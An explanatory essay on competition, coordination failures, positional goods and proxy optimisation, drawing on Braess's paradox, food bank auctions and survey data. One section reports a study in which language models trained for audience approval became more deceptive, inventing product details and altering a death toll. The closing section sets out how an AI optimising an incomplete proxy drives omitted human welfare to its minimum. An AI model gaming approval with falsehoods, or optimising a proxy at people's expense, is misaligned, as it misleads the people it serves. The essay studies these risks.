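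Now the council opens a free link from A to B that takes no time. The first driver to go from Start to A to B to End needs only about 20 + 0 + 20 = 40 minutes, a saving of 25. Others copy her, and both narrow stretches fill up. Even with all 4,000 cars on it, a narrow stretch takes 40 minutes, less than the 45 minutes on a wide road. So it is always quicker to reach B through A than by the wide road, and always quicker to get from A to End through B than by the wide road. All 4,000 drivers therefore use the link, and every journey takes 40 + 0 + 40 = 80 minutes.

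A driver who goes back to an old route alone gains nothing, because the trip would take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes, according to *Braess's Paradox as a Routing Problem* by HEGL, a mathematics group at Heidelberg University. The new road has made everybody's journey 15 minutes longer, although every driver is still choosing the quickest route available. This result is Pareto-worse than the starting point, so it meets the strictest standard for harm.

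Someone who could direct every car would still use the link. They would get the lowest average travel time by sending 500 drivers along it and 1,750 along each of the old routes. Each narrow stretch would then carry 2,250 cars and take 22.5 minutes. The 500 drivers on the link would arrive in 45 minutes and the other 3,500 in 67.5, for an average of about 64.7. That average is slightly better than the 65 minutes everyone took before the link opened, but the 3,500 are worse off. If drivers took turns, each using the link one day in eight, they would all be slightly better off over time.

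Real cities may have run into the paradox. After Stuttgart invested in roads in 1969, traffic did not improve until the city closed a newly built section, and traffic around Seoul sped up after the city removed an expressway. But some people stop making a trip when a road closes, which could also explain the improvements. In 1983 Richard Steinberg and Willard Zangwill calculated that, under certain assumptions, a new route added at random is about as likely to cause the paradox as not.

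### The price of anarchy

In traffic, the *price of anarchy* is the total travel time in the worst equilibrium when drivers choose their own routes, divided by the lowest total anyone could arrange. With the link open, it is 80/64.7, or about 1.24. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that it never exceeds 4/3 on any road network where delays are linear, meaning that a stretch with x cars takes ax + b minutes for some non-negative constants a and b. The limit holds for any number of roads and drivers, wherever the drivers are going.

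A short proof compares the equilibrium with the best plan. Suppose a road carries x cars at equilibrium and would carry y under the best plan. Let E be everyone's total travel time at equilibrium and M the total under the best plan.

1. At equilibrium every driver is already on the quickest route, given the current delays. If we froze those delays and moved everyone to the routes in the best plan, the total could not fall. So E is at most the sum of (ax + b)y over all roads.
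2. On each road, (ax + b)y is larger than the true cost under the best plan, (ay + b)y, by ay(x − y). Since y(x − y) is never more than x²/4, the difference is at most a quarter of ax², and so at most a quarter of what that road costs at equilibrium.
3. Adding up the roads gives E ≤ M + E/4, and therefore E ≤ 4M/3.

The same result limits how much a new road can slow traffic. The old traffic pattern is still possible after the road opens, so M is no higher than the old total, and the new equilibrium can be at most a third slower than the old one. In Braess's network, no free link could make the journey longer than about 87 minutes.

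However, a high price of anarchy doesn't mean that anyone has been harmed. Consider an example with the same structure as one the economist Arthur Pigou gave in 1920. A thousand drivers can take a wide road that always takes one minute or a narrow one that takes x/1,000 minutes when x drivers use it. The narrow road is never slower, so they all take it, and each trip takes a minute. If half used each road, the average would be 45 seconds. The price of anarchy is therefore 4/3, the highest possible with linear delays, yet nobody is worse off than if the narrow road did not exist. In Braess's example, the price of anarchy is lower, but the drivers are worse off than before. The price of anarchy compares an outcome with the best possible one, whereas Alexander's argument is about a decline from where people started.

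The limit also depends on delays being linear. If the delay on Pigou's narrow road rose with the tenth power of the traffic, the ratio would be about 3.5, and it grows without bound as the power increases. So the theorem gives little reason to expect small losses in a fishery that collapses once the catch passes some threshold.

### When self-interest is efficient

Economists can contrast these examples with the first welfare theorem, which Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu each proved in a general form in 1951. Under this theorem, when people trade for their own benefit and certain conditions hold, the result is Pareto-efficient.

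Suppose Maya and Tom have each bought the goods they like best among those they can afford. Then no other division of the same goods could make Maya better off without making Tom worse off. In such a division, Maya's new goods would have to cost more than she had to spend, or she would have bought them already. Tom's would have to cost at least as much as he had to spend, or he could have bought them and had money left over for something else he wanted. Together, the new goods would then cost more than the old ones, which is impossible because they are the same goods at the same prices. Neither person ends up worse off than at the start, because each could have refused to trade.

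The theorem requires that nobody is big enough to set prices, that buyers know what they are getting, that everyone would always like a little more of something, and that everything people care about has an owner and a price. The harmful cases break at least one of these conditions. The lake and traffic cases break the last one, because nobody pays for dirtying the water or delaying other drivers. Alexander also imagines coffee growers who discover a pesticide that raises their yield but makes customers sick, and those customers don't know what they are buying.

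A toll can remove the harm. When drivers are spread across the routes in the best pattern, one more car on a narrow stretch delays each of the 2,250 others by a hundredth of a minute, or 22.5 minutes in total. If the council charges each driver a toll worth that much time on each narrow stretch, the route over the link takes 45 minutes and carries tolls worth another 45, for a total of 90. Each old route takes 67.5 minutes and carries a toll worth 22.5, which also totals 90, so drivers have no reason to move away from the best pattern. If the council then pays the money back in equal shares, worth about 25.3 minutes each, every driver's total falls to about 64.7 minutes. The link now makes all 4,000 drivers slightly better off, provided they put the same value on their time.

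Efficiency is a low standard, however. Alexander describes a garment maker who would like to pay his workers more but would lose his customers to cheaper rivals. A market like that can satisfy every condition of the theorem while its workers live in misery, because raising their wages would make somebody else worse off. That is a serious complaint about who gets what, but it is different from the claim that competition leaves everyone worse off. The example also points to a weakness in the fourth premise. The garment makers may be no further ahead of one another, but their customers pay less for clothes. For competition to benefit nobody, it must affect only the competitors, or the prize must be fixed, as it is in a contest for status.

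### How often the traps close

In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that competition is usually fierce enough for the argument to work. He thinks people who despair about competition are picturing something like perfect competition: many buyers and sellers, identical products, free entry, full information and no transport costs. A seller in that market can charge only what it costs to produce one more unit, so any firm that spends money on kindness fails. Real firms differ in what they sell and where, so a café with loyal customers can pay its staff decently and survive.

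Mowshowitz goes through Alexander's examples one at a time. Most employers pay more than the minimum wage, military budgets in most countries stay at a tolerable share of the economy, and scientists have worked together to improve their statistical methods. He gives no figures, and some of the successes he lists still involve a loss, since rivals could save even a modest military budget by disarming together. But the list is good evidence against the idea that competition goes on until nothing of value remains. His one large concession is that none of this would protect us from a superhuman AI or another extremely strong optimiser.

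Alexander accepts more of this than his gloomier passages suggest. He lists four things that hold the process back: spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers or voters, and coordination. A coffee grower loses buyers by ruining the beans and workers by paying too little. He worries that these restraints are fragile and that technology will weaken them, for instance when a robot can pick coffee more cheaply than a person. Mowshowitz replies to the pesticide example that poison does not keep getting into the coffee. Food inspectors and lawsuits are probably a large part of the reason, which suggests that the second premise often fails because people have worked to prevent it from holding.

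The fifth premise is also weaker than it looks, since most people meet their rivals more than once. Suppose Tom will play quietly as long as Maya does, but will play loudly every evening after she first turns up the volume. By turning it up, she gains 1 tonight but loses 2 on every later evening. She then does at least as well by staying quiet if the chance of another evening together is always at least one in three. The threat of retaliation works less well among a thousand fish farmers, who may not know who is polluting and cannot punish one farm without hurting the rest.

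Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* suggests a simpler way out, which is to assume that people are 95% selfish rather than completely selfish. Suppose a fish farmer values another farmer's dollar at five cents. His filter saves him $1 and saves the other 999 farmers $999 in total, which he values at about $50, so he still won't pay $300 for it. He would have to value their dollars at about 30 cents each. A little kindness therefore wouldn't save the lake, though it is enough when the sacrifice is small or the number of people helped is very large.

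In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described how people share resources in practice. Residents of Törbel, a Swiss village, have shared alpine pastures for centuries. A rule from 1517 barred anyone from sending more cows up the mountain in summer than they could feed through the winter, and the official who fined offenders kept half of the fines. In Alanya, Turkey, fishers who had been fighting over the best spots drew lots for them each September and then moved along by one spot every day. If a boat stayed put, the crew due to fish there next had good reason to object.

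Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tended to have clear limits on who could use the resource, rules the users had helped to write, monitoring, and penalties that started small. She also described fisheries and irrigation schemes where users failed to agree and went on damaging what they shared. Her cases show that the fifth premise can be false even when no government or market makes it false. She chose them to learn what separates success from failure, so they don't show how often the premise is false.

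### Language models that compete for approval

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested the second premise by training language models to win over an audience and checking whether the models became less honest. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles, with 1,024 training items of each kind. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most of the audience preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's reasons.

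El and Zou tested the trained models on new items against the untrained originals. The trained models won between 50.1% and 57.5% of the time, depending on the model, task and method. In the one case they checked with real people, participants also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%).

Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for harmful content. The table shows the share of messages in which it found some, before and after training with text feedback. The last two columns show the average relative change across both models and both training methods, for two simulated audiences.

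| | Qwen | Llama | Change, first audience | Change, second audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales claims | 0.91% to 1.27% | 2.28% to 2.60% | +29.1% | +18.0% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.69% to 29.87% | 23.02% to 24.97% | +9.8% | +19.3% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.70% to 7.23% | 5.08% to 6.41% | +25.4% | 0.0% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.60% to 1.86% | 0.98% to 1.37% | +22.1% | −5.7% |
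| Disinformation on social media | 1.66% to 4.79% | 7.78% to 5.53% | +71.1% | +9.2% |

Most of the rates rose, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the listing gave no material, and another changed the reported death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80. The largest relative increase was in Qwen's disinformation on social media, which rose 188.6%, from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts, while Llama's fell.

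The pattern is less clear with the second audience, which El and Zou described to GPT-4o-mini by age, education and income instead of by biography. Seven of the 20 measurements fell, compared with two of 20 for the first audience. Populism and misleading sales claims rose with both audiences, so the evidence is strongest for those two.

The simulated customers saw only the pitches and had no product listing to check them against, so the model faced no penalty for false claims. The buyers in the coffee growers example couldn't see the pesticide either. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication. The experiment also doesn't test most of Alexander's argument. During training, each model competed only with another draft of its own, no rival had to copy a successful lie to survive, and nobody measured whether the audience ended up worse off. The experiment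 does support the second premise, that training to win can make a system less honest when winning depends on approval and the audience can't check the claims.

### Food banks that bid against one another

Feeding America, a US charity, receives hundreds of millions of pounds of donated food a year and has to divide it among about 210 regional food banks, all of which would like more. This problem looks well suited to a central planner. Until 2005 the charity used a queue, described in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017). The food bank that had received the least food relative to the number of poor people in its area was offered the next truckload and had four to six hours to accept it. If it refused, the load still counted as food it had received.

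The queue met its objective almost perfectly. A food bank with 1% more need received 1.01% more food by weight. But most of the food banks' supplies came from local donors, and Feeding America didn't know what they already had. For example, it offered potatoes to the food bank in Idaho, which had a warehouse full of them.

Canice Prendergast, an economist, helped to design the replacement, in which the food banks bid against one another with an internal currency called shares. It works as follows:

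1. Each food bank receives shares in proportion to the need in its area. It can't buy shares with money or spend them on anything but donated goods.
2. Twice each weekday, food banks submit sealed bids for truckloads, and the highest bidder pays what it bid.
3. Bids can be negative, so a food bank can earn shares by taking a load that nobody wants.
4. At midnight, Feeding America hands the day's spent shares back to all the food banks, again in proportion to need.

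Smaller food banks can also borrow shares and split a truckload with others.

The bids showed that food banks' needs differed widely. A pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce, because many food banks already had more produce than they could use. Food banks with generous local donors bought small amounts of expensive food and left some of their shares unspent, which kept prices down for the rest. The rest received 66% more of the cheaper foods than they had under the queue, and 10% more of the expensive ones.

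Prendergast (2022), in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, estimated that the reallocation raised the value of the food by 21%, or $115 million a year, and that shorter journeys saved another $16 million. Altmann, in *Choice by Design*, used both winning and losing bids to estimate what each food bank needed, then simulated a return to the queue. In that simulation, the auction was worth as much as 32.7% more food. An earlier version, *Choice, Welfare, and Market Design* (Altmann, 2023), put the figure at 17.1%, so the size of the gain depends heavily on the model, though both versions found a gain.

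Altmann estimates that 87.9% of food banks were better off on average despite their conflicting preferences, and found none that was worse off by a statistically significant amount. Food banks could appeal to a fairness committee if they thought they had been treated unfairly, but by 2017 none had. Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025) reports that the auction was still running twice a day twenty years after it began.

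Prendergast's results partly support the first welfare theorem. An earlier working paper, *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2016), showed that if food banks take prices as given, the system can distribute food as efficiently as a planner could, including food that never passes through the auction. But a committee that included food bank directors had to create those conditions, and it met for more than a year to settle the rules. One member began by announcing that he was a socialist who didn't believe in markets, and later became one of the system's keenest users. Prendergast also notes that the setting is unusual because so much food arrives every day that a food bank loses little by waiting for what it wants, and because the same food banks will be bidding for years to come.

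The estimates measure value by what food banks were willing to bid, so they don't show whether clients were healthier or happier. Still, these were real organisations competing for scarce goods, and they mostly ended up with more of what they needed. They gained because they had different stock and different clients. If those had been the same everywhere, the old queue would have worked about as well.

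## The argument that satisfied needs leave people with conflicting desires

The food banks were competing for things that a well-stocked warehouse could have supplied. David Manheim argues that once people have enough of such things, they want increasingly different and arbitrary ones, so they have more to disagree about as their society grows richer. If he is right, conflict is partly a result of successful optimisation, and more optimisation won't remove it.

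His argument has five steps:

1. Early humans shared a few simple desires: food, victory in fights over resources, sex, and safety for their relatives and friends.
2. Prosperous societies can meet the needs behind those desires, and mostly have.
3. The drive to optimise continues after that, and has to push in some direction.
4. The original needs no longer favour any particular direction, so noise and accidents of history settle it, differently for different people.
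5. So as resources grow and people need less, they find more to disagree about.

People who have enough to eat can start to care a great deal about details such as which cheese they buy. Manheim thinks that fighting over resources turned into seeking status in much the same way, and that sexual tastes multiplied once birth control separated sex from having children. One commenter on his essay compares this to a radio tuner that keeps adjusting after it has found the station, and responds to static because the signal can't get any better.

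Manheim thinks the same has happened to morality. Protecting babies and relatives was once hard enough to occupy everyone, but people now argue over how much the lives of animals or criminals should count. A tiny difference in values can matter a lot on a large scale. Suppose Tom gives a hen's life no weight and Maya gives it a thousandth of the weight of a human's. They might never notice the difference on a small farm, but if a country kills a billion hens a year, Tom sees no loss and Maya sees the equivalent of a million human deaths.

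Another commenter doubts that human values were ever so simple, since hunter-gatherers also want happiness, meaning and approval. If that is right, people may have conflicting desires even when they are poor, and wealth may only give them the chance to act on those desires.

### Why agreement fails at the extremes

Manheim takes part of his argument from Scott Alexander, who wrote about measures that agree in ordinary cases and diverge in extreme ones. People with strong arms usually have strong grips, but the person with the strongest arms rarely has the strongest grip. Suppose both kinds of strength follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.9. People whose arm strength is 3 standard deviations above average will, on average, have a grip about 2.7 standard deviations above average. That is still an extraordinary grip, but many more people have slightly weaker arms, and a few of them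 will have a stronger grip.

Happiness is similar. Everyone can agree that a healthy millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in constant pain. But Alexander finds that which countries are happiest depends on how happiness is measured. Scandinavian countries come top when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when people report positive emotions, and African countries when people say how meaningful their lives are.

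Alexander thinks moral theories diverge even further. Under nearly all of them, charity is good and theft is wrong. But following one theory to its extreme might mean filling the universe with rats on heroin, while following another might mean spending eternity singing hymns. He compares them to two train lines that share a track through San Francisco and under the bay, then split and end in different cities. Passengers who get off before the split can take either train.

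The arm-strength and train analogies have different implications for optimisation. Someone who picks a team by arm strength will still get people with excellent grips, though not the best ones. But after the train lines split, each mile towards one city can take a passenger further from the other. Manheim's argument is much more worrying if human values are like the trains. Some of Alexander's readers concluded that people should stay on the shared track by sticking to changes that most moral theories approve of.

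### Status as the remaining want

A different commenter agrees with Manheim that people's remaining desires conflict, but disagrees that these desires are noise. The commenter thinks they are mostly a wish for status, which is as basic as the wish for food. Manheim replies that tastes in food and sex don't fit this explanation, and that accidents still decide whether people compete at tennis, at video games or for academic citations. The commenter answers that these different kinds of competition look like one simple value that people pursue wherever they can.

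In Manheim's explanation, people clash because their values have diverged, while in the other they clash because they all want the same thing, to be first.

Phil Goetz developed the status explanation in an earlier essay, after reading the memoirs of the Hollywood figures George Hamilton and Robert Evans. He calls a value "non-positional" if it depends on a thing's own properties, and "positional" if it depends on how the thing ranks against others of its kind. For example, a collector who loves antique cars for their beauty values them non-positionally, while a collector who enjoys her Fabergé eggs only when she can show them to someone, preferably someone with a slightly worse collection, values them positionally. Goetz first presented this as a difference between men and women, but then dropped those labels and said that real people have both kinds of value.

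Goetz is concerned with a future AI that tries to give everyone what they want. He thinks satisfying non-positional values would be hard for it and satisfying positional values would be impossible, because it can hardly raise one person's status without lowering someone else's. If everyone got a Rolls-Royce, nobody's status would change. He jokes darkly that the best way to raise average status might be to leave only one man and one woman alive.

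Celebrity memoirs are weak evidence of what other people want. Goetz argues that the rich and famous show what other people would want if they could have it. His readers reply that people who already crave status are more likely to become famous, and that fame may change what people want.

Fred Hirsch, who coined the term "positional good", made a broader argument in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). As his son Donald explains in *Note Biografiche*, a memorial to Hirsch, the book also counted as positional things that get worse with crowding, and contrasted positional goods with material goods, whose supply can keep growing as productivity rises. Hirsch argued that families spend a larger share of their income on positional goods as they get richer, so growth increasingly fails to give them what they are paying for.

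The Harvard Crimson's *Progress on Tiptoe* (1977), a review of the book, compares this to a circus where one man stands on tiptoe for a better view. Soon everyone is on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. Shaharit's *If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better* (2016) uses the same image in its title.

### Ten hours for nothing

Suppose a chess club has ten equally good players, and each can spend 10 hours practising before a tournament. Players who practise rank above those who don't, and players who make the same choice tie. To each player, ranking above another player is as good as gaining 2 hours of free time, and ranking below one is as bad as losing 2 hours.

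| | Value of rank, in hours | Hours of practice | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody practises, each player | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One player practises, that player | +18 | 10 | +8 |
| One player practises, each of the others | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| All ten practise, each player | 0 | 10 | −10 |

A player who practises alone rises above the nine others and ends up 8 hours better off. The gain from practising is the same however many of the others do it, so all ten practise. They tie as before, but each has lost 10 hours. The result is Pareto-worse than the start, and the club has lost 100 hours in total.

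The loss depends on how much the players enjoy practice. If they enjoy it half as much as their other pastimes, each loses the equivalent of only 5 hours, and if they enjoy it just as much, they lose nothing.

It also depends on the players caring more about rank in chess than about rank in free time. Suppose they dislike having less free time than another player as much as ranking below one at chess. A player who practised alone would then gain 18 hours' worth of rank at chess, lose 18 hours' worth of rank in free time, and still be 10 hours short, so nobody would practise. The economist Robert Frank (2005) makes the same point about arms races in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*. Countries overspend on weapons because falling behind a rival in weapons is more dangerous than falling behind in living standards.

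Frank uses two thought experiments to identify the goods for which rank matters most. In the first, you choose between a 4,000-square-foot house when others have 6,000 and a 3,000-square-foot house when others have 2,000. Most people choose the smaller house that is bigger than everyone else's. In the second, you choose between four weeks of holiday when others have six and two weeks when others have one. Most people choose the four weeks. Frank concludes that people will tend to buy too much housing and take too little time off.

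Surveys broadly support the contrast, although it isn't absolute. As *Mea Culpa* reports, Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson found that Swedes cared a lot about how their income and cars compared with other people's, but much less about how their leisure and car safety compared. Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman found that people cared more about their relative position in houses and cars than in holidays and insurance, but still cared considerably about both of the latter.

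Frank also points to the size of American houses. The median new house grew from under 1,600 square feet in 1980 to over 2,100 in 2001, about twice the growth he thinks typical incomes would predict. He suggests that the rich built larger houses, which raised the standard for people slightly below them, and so on down the income scale. Other changes, such as easier mortgages, could have had a similar effect, and he doesn't rule them out.

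In *Are Positional Externalities Different?*, Frank argues that these races not only hurt people's pride but also impose large economic costs on those who can't easily avoid them. For example, an American family that spends less on housing than its neighbours may have to send its children to a worse school.

Hirsch's critics think he classed too many goods as positional. Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch’s Social Limits to Growth*, points out that there can be only 500 chief executives of Fortune 500 companies, but an economy can create more good jobs. Donald Hirsch adds that even education isn't purely positional, because a better-educated workforce can produce more.

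The status explanation also fits poorly with the idea that these conflicts begin only after people have met their needs. Frank argues that humans evolved to care about rank partly because high-ranking people still ate during famines. Hirsch's son Philip, a geographer who has worked in rural Southeast Asia, suspects that competition over education may be older in East and Southeast Asia than in Europe or North America. People wanted status long before they were rich, though wealth may give them more to spend on it.

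### Different tastes and less rivalry

A commenter points out to Manheim that different tastes in food need not conflict, as with Maya's fish and Tom's lentils. Random tastes can even reduce conflict over scarce things. Suppose ten people are choosing among ten flats. If they all prefer the same flat, only one can have their favourite. If each person's favourite is random, about 6.5 people on average can have theirs. So noise in what people want for themselves can leave more of them satisfied.

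Manheim replies that nobody can draw a sharp line between preferences and moral values, and that moral values diverge too. This is a fair point about decisions that bind everyone, since Maya and Tom can buy different cheeses but must live under the same laws about hens. His argument is therefore strongest for shared rules, and growing variety in private tastes does little to support it.

### Many ladders

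Status might be less scarce than Goetz assumes if people can compete for it in different ways. One of his readers imagines the owner of second-rate Fabergé eggs deciding that roses are what really count, and pitying people who wasted their money on better eggs. Manheim similarly suggests that someone could take pride in being the best left-handed pitcher in minor-league baseball.

A commenter objects that many small zero-sum contests still add up to zero, since every pitcher who comes first in some narrow category pushes another down. But the commenter allows an exception when people care about different contests by different amounts. Suppose Maya beats Tom at chess, Tom beats Maya at gardening, and each gains as much from winning as they would have lost by coming second.

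| | Maya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Both value each contest at 5 | +5 − 5 = 0 | −5 + 5 = 0 |
| Maya values chess at 8 and gardening at 2, and Tom the reverse | +8 − 2 = +6 | −2 + 8 = +6 |

In the second case both gain, for the same reason they gained by swapping tea for chocolate. Another commenter adds that this can work widely only if status within a small group matters as much to its members as status in the wider world would, and if people can keep creating new groups.

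Goetz's readers disagree about whether people can care so little about the wider world. One argues that all the ladders belong to a single larger one. In this reader's view, the world's best player of the video game World of Warcraft ranks below the hundredth-best tennis player and would gladly swap places. The same reader recalls dominating German competitions at school, but then starting to care about the orchestra and debating contests that were out of reach. Another reader replies that a universal ranking ruins everyone's chances only if it is the only ranking people care about.

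Neither view has data behind it, but Frank's evidence on comparisons gives some support to the second. He finds that people care most about their rank among those near them. This makes distant winners easier to ignore, but someone still has to rank last in each neighbourhood.

### Losing in a rich world

Growth may benefit even people who always lose the competition for status. One of Goetz's readers grants that most people might be in that position forever, but argues that they could still greatly prefer some possible worlds to this one. If a new invention gives each chess player 15 extra hours of free time and they waste 10 on practice, they still gain 5 hours. Another reader points out that dividing the universe equally among people with nothing in common would still be much better than the present.

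Growth that threatens the rank of people at the top can be a loss by their own standards, if rank matters enough to them. One commenter gives the example of Kim Jong Il, who ruled North Korea until 2011. Opening the country's borders might have made him richer along with everyone else, but it would have reduced his power. Such cases are a reason to doubt that growth can please everybody, but not to think that it leaves most people worse off.

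### Changing what people want

Another suggestion is to help people want things that everyone can have. Some of Goetz's readers note that people can feel proud and respected without outranking anyone, and that friends often persuade one another to care less about status.

Goetz answers that this changes people's values instead of satisfying them. Designers who forbid an AI to alter people's basic goals can't make an exception for goals they find inconvenient. He also rejects giving everyone the *feeling* of high status, because someone who wants to outrank others doesn't get what they want by only feeling that they do.

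He is right if a better outcome means satisfying the preferences people started with, but the change could still be an improvement by other standards. Chess players who learn to enjoy the game without caring who wins get back their 10 hours, and may be happier too. One reader also distinguishes between people persuading each other, which leaves them free to disagree, and a machine rewriting their wishes.

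Manheim's own argument makes it harder to insist that existing desires should never be changed. If someone wants to be first at a particular video game only because of noise and historical accident, it is less obvious that a good society must protect that wish from change.

### Whether richer people disagree more

Manheim gives no data for his claim that people disagree more as more of their needs are met, but international surveys offer some. The World Values Survey collected answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. Of 40 values it asked about throughout, 27 came to vary more between countries. For example, the spread in national views on whether homosexuality is justifiable grew by 141%. Richer countries' values also tended to be more unusual.

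This seems to support Manheim, but a growing gap between Australia and Pakistan doesn't mean that two Australians disagree more than they used to. The survey shows disagreement rising within some countries and falling within others, with no general trend. The differences between countries also don't look very random, since countries with similar incomes tend to have similar values and neighbouring countries have grown more alike. If prosperity left values to chance, the values of rich countries should have diverged without any pattern.

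In *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering*, Young, Ackland and colleagues (2026) studied disagreement within countries more directly. They used an algorithm to divide each country's respondents into two camps based on their answers to 14 questions about social issues, the economy and democracy. They then measured how far apart the camps were, how much people disagreed within each camp, and how equal the camps were in size.

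Across 114 samples from 57 countries, a country's level of human development had no significant link to the distance between its camps, but more developed countries had camps of more equal size. This could still mean more disagreement in daily life, because two people picked at random are more likely to belong to different camps. The chance is 18% if one camp contains 90% of the population and 50% if the camps are equal.

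Less developed countries typically had a large conservative camp and a small liberal one. In more developed countries both camps were more liberal, and in the most developed ones the liberal camp was usually larger. So people's opinions seem to move in the same direction as countries develop, but at different speeds. This differs from Manheim's picture, in which values drift apart at random.

Young and colleagues found no clear evidence of growing polarisation worldwide. Opposing camps moved slightly further apart between 1999 and 2022, but disagreement within them also grew. The United States did become more polarised, mostly between 2008 and 2020. It was already rich in 1988, but its camps stayed about the same distance apart for the next twenty years, so wealth alone can't explain the change.

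Older evidence conflicts with Manheim's claim. Schwartz and Sagie (2000), in *Value consensus and importance a cross-national study*, surveyed 7,856 teachers in 42 nations and found that economic and social development was associated with more agreement about values within a country, while democracy was associated with less. Teachers may not represent everyone, but the result suggests that some of the disagreement in rich countries comes from political freedom rather than wealth.

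The best support for Manheim's argument comes from research on how men's and women's preferences differ. Falk and Hermle (2018), in *Relationship of Gender Differences in Preferences to Economic Development and Gender Equality*, tested whether people express their differences more freely once they no longer have to focus on survival. They used data from about 80,000 people in 76 countries on patience, trust, altruism, and willingness to take risks, repay kindness and punish unkindness. Men and women differed more in richer countries on all six measures. An index of these differences correlated at 0.67 with the logarithm of income per person.

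Falk and Hermle also reported larger differences in countries with more gender equality. *More on the Influence of Gender Equality on Gender Differences* (Cerioli and Formozov, 2024) reanalysed the data with established measures of equality and found only weak evidence for that link, though the link with economic development remained.

The average differences between the sexes were small. The largest, in willingness to take risks, was 0.17 standard deviations worldwide, far less than the variation among people of the same sex. These differences also don't necessarily create conflict. A patient person can lend money to an impatient one, and both may be happy with the deal.

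### From disagreement to harm

Wealth could make people disagree more without making them worse off. Suppose Maya and Tom disagree about their city's budget, and Maya's favourite plan always gives Tom 90% of the benefit he would get from his own. When the city is poor, Tom would get 10 units of benefit from his plan and 9 from Maya's. When it is rich, these figures are 100 and 90. Tom's stake in the disagreement has grown from 1 unit to 10, but he is far better off even if Maya always gets her way.

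The pessimist needs another premise to get from more disagreement to worse outcomes. The premise could be that people fight so hard over their differences that they use up the gains. Tom gained 81 units as the city grew richer, so he would have to lose more than that in the quarrel. Or it could be that what the winners want harms the losers, as when two train lines run in opposite directions. A city that pursues Maya's plan with enough money and determination could then leave Tom worse off than he was when the city was poor. But this could happen only if Maya can impose her plan and no rule keeps Tom from falling below his starting point.

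The status explanation includes a harm that Manheim's argument lacks, because the chess players waste their time. But that harm isn't inevitable either. Frank recommends taxes to discourage positional spending, and these would work much like the road toll. If the club charged each player the equivalent of 9 hours for practising, nobody would gain by practising, and all ten would keep their free time.

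*Assume the Positional*, a critique of Frank's proposals, accepts that positional goods are scarce but argues that various mechanisms already reduce the waste and that Frank exaggerates the need for government action. The chess club, for instance, could agree to limit practice.

A remedy may also be harder to agree on when people start out unequal. *Cardinal Sins?* presents a model in which competition for status is inefficient, but the plan that maximises total welfare can leave the rich worse off than competition does. People who are already far ahead may therefore prefer to keep competing, unlike the members of the chess club, who all gain from a truce because they would have tied anyway.

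## Optimising an incomplete measure of what people want

Anyone who sets a tax or arranges a truce to end a race for status has to rely on things they can measure, such as hours of practice or the size of a house. The same limit applies to landlords, ministries and machines. Even when the goal is to improve people's lives, they usually increase a proxy for it.

The best-known warning about proxies is Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart formulated in 1975 while writing about British monetary policy. *goodhart as epistemologist* explains that the money supply had a fairly stable relationship with prices and economic activity, which broke down once policymakers targeted the money supply to control the other two. The law applies to measures that stand in for something nobody can observe directly. The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a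 target, is too broad, since a thermostat targets the temperature it measures without making temperature a worse measure. Temperature is still an incomplete measure of what Maya and Tom want from their flat, because their thermostat could hold it at exactly 21°C all winter while mould spread across the bedroom walls.

The pessimist has to show that raising the proxy makes people worse off, not just that the proxy becomes less informative. Limited resources are a reason to think it does, because whatever the proxy omits competes with what it includes for the same money, time or space. Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) compares the features of the world that people care about to parties bargaining over a fixed budget, where the proxy represents only some of them. One feature might be Maya's well-being and another Tom's, so the proxy could leave out one person's well-being.

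### Why omitted features fall to their minimum

Neth builds on a model from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. It has four parts:

1. A state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature people care about. Each feature has a lower bound.
2. Every state has a cost, which rises with every feature, and only states within a fixed cost limit are feasible.
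3. True utility depends on all the features and rises with each of them.
4. The proxy depends on only some of the features and rises with each of those.

An optimiser then moves through feasible states until the proxy is as high as it can be. If an omitted feature, such as Tom's well-being, is still above its minimum, lowering it slightly reduces the cost and leaves the proxy unchanged. This leaves room under the cost limit to increase an included feature, such as Maya's well-being, which raises the proxy. The optimiser can therefore settle only where every omitted feature is at its minimum.

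Nobody in this proof wishes Tom any harm. He loses because his well-being uses resources that could raise the score.

The proof assumes that wants compete, so that lowering an omitted feature always frees resources for the others, but this is often false. A bakery that counts only loaves still has a reason not to work its bakers until they collapse, because they would then bake nothing. The result therefore fails where satisfying one want helps to satisfy another.

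The minimum also needn't be terrible. If the law guarantees every tenant a heated room, Tom's minimum is a dull evening rather than hypothermia.

### Losses without limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which the damage can be arbitrarily large. For every level of utility u, however low, the set of states that stay within the resource limit and give at least u must be compact, which here means that it includes its edges and doesn't go on forever. Moving far enough in any direction therefore leads to a state that either exceeds the resource limit or gives less utility than u.

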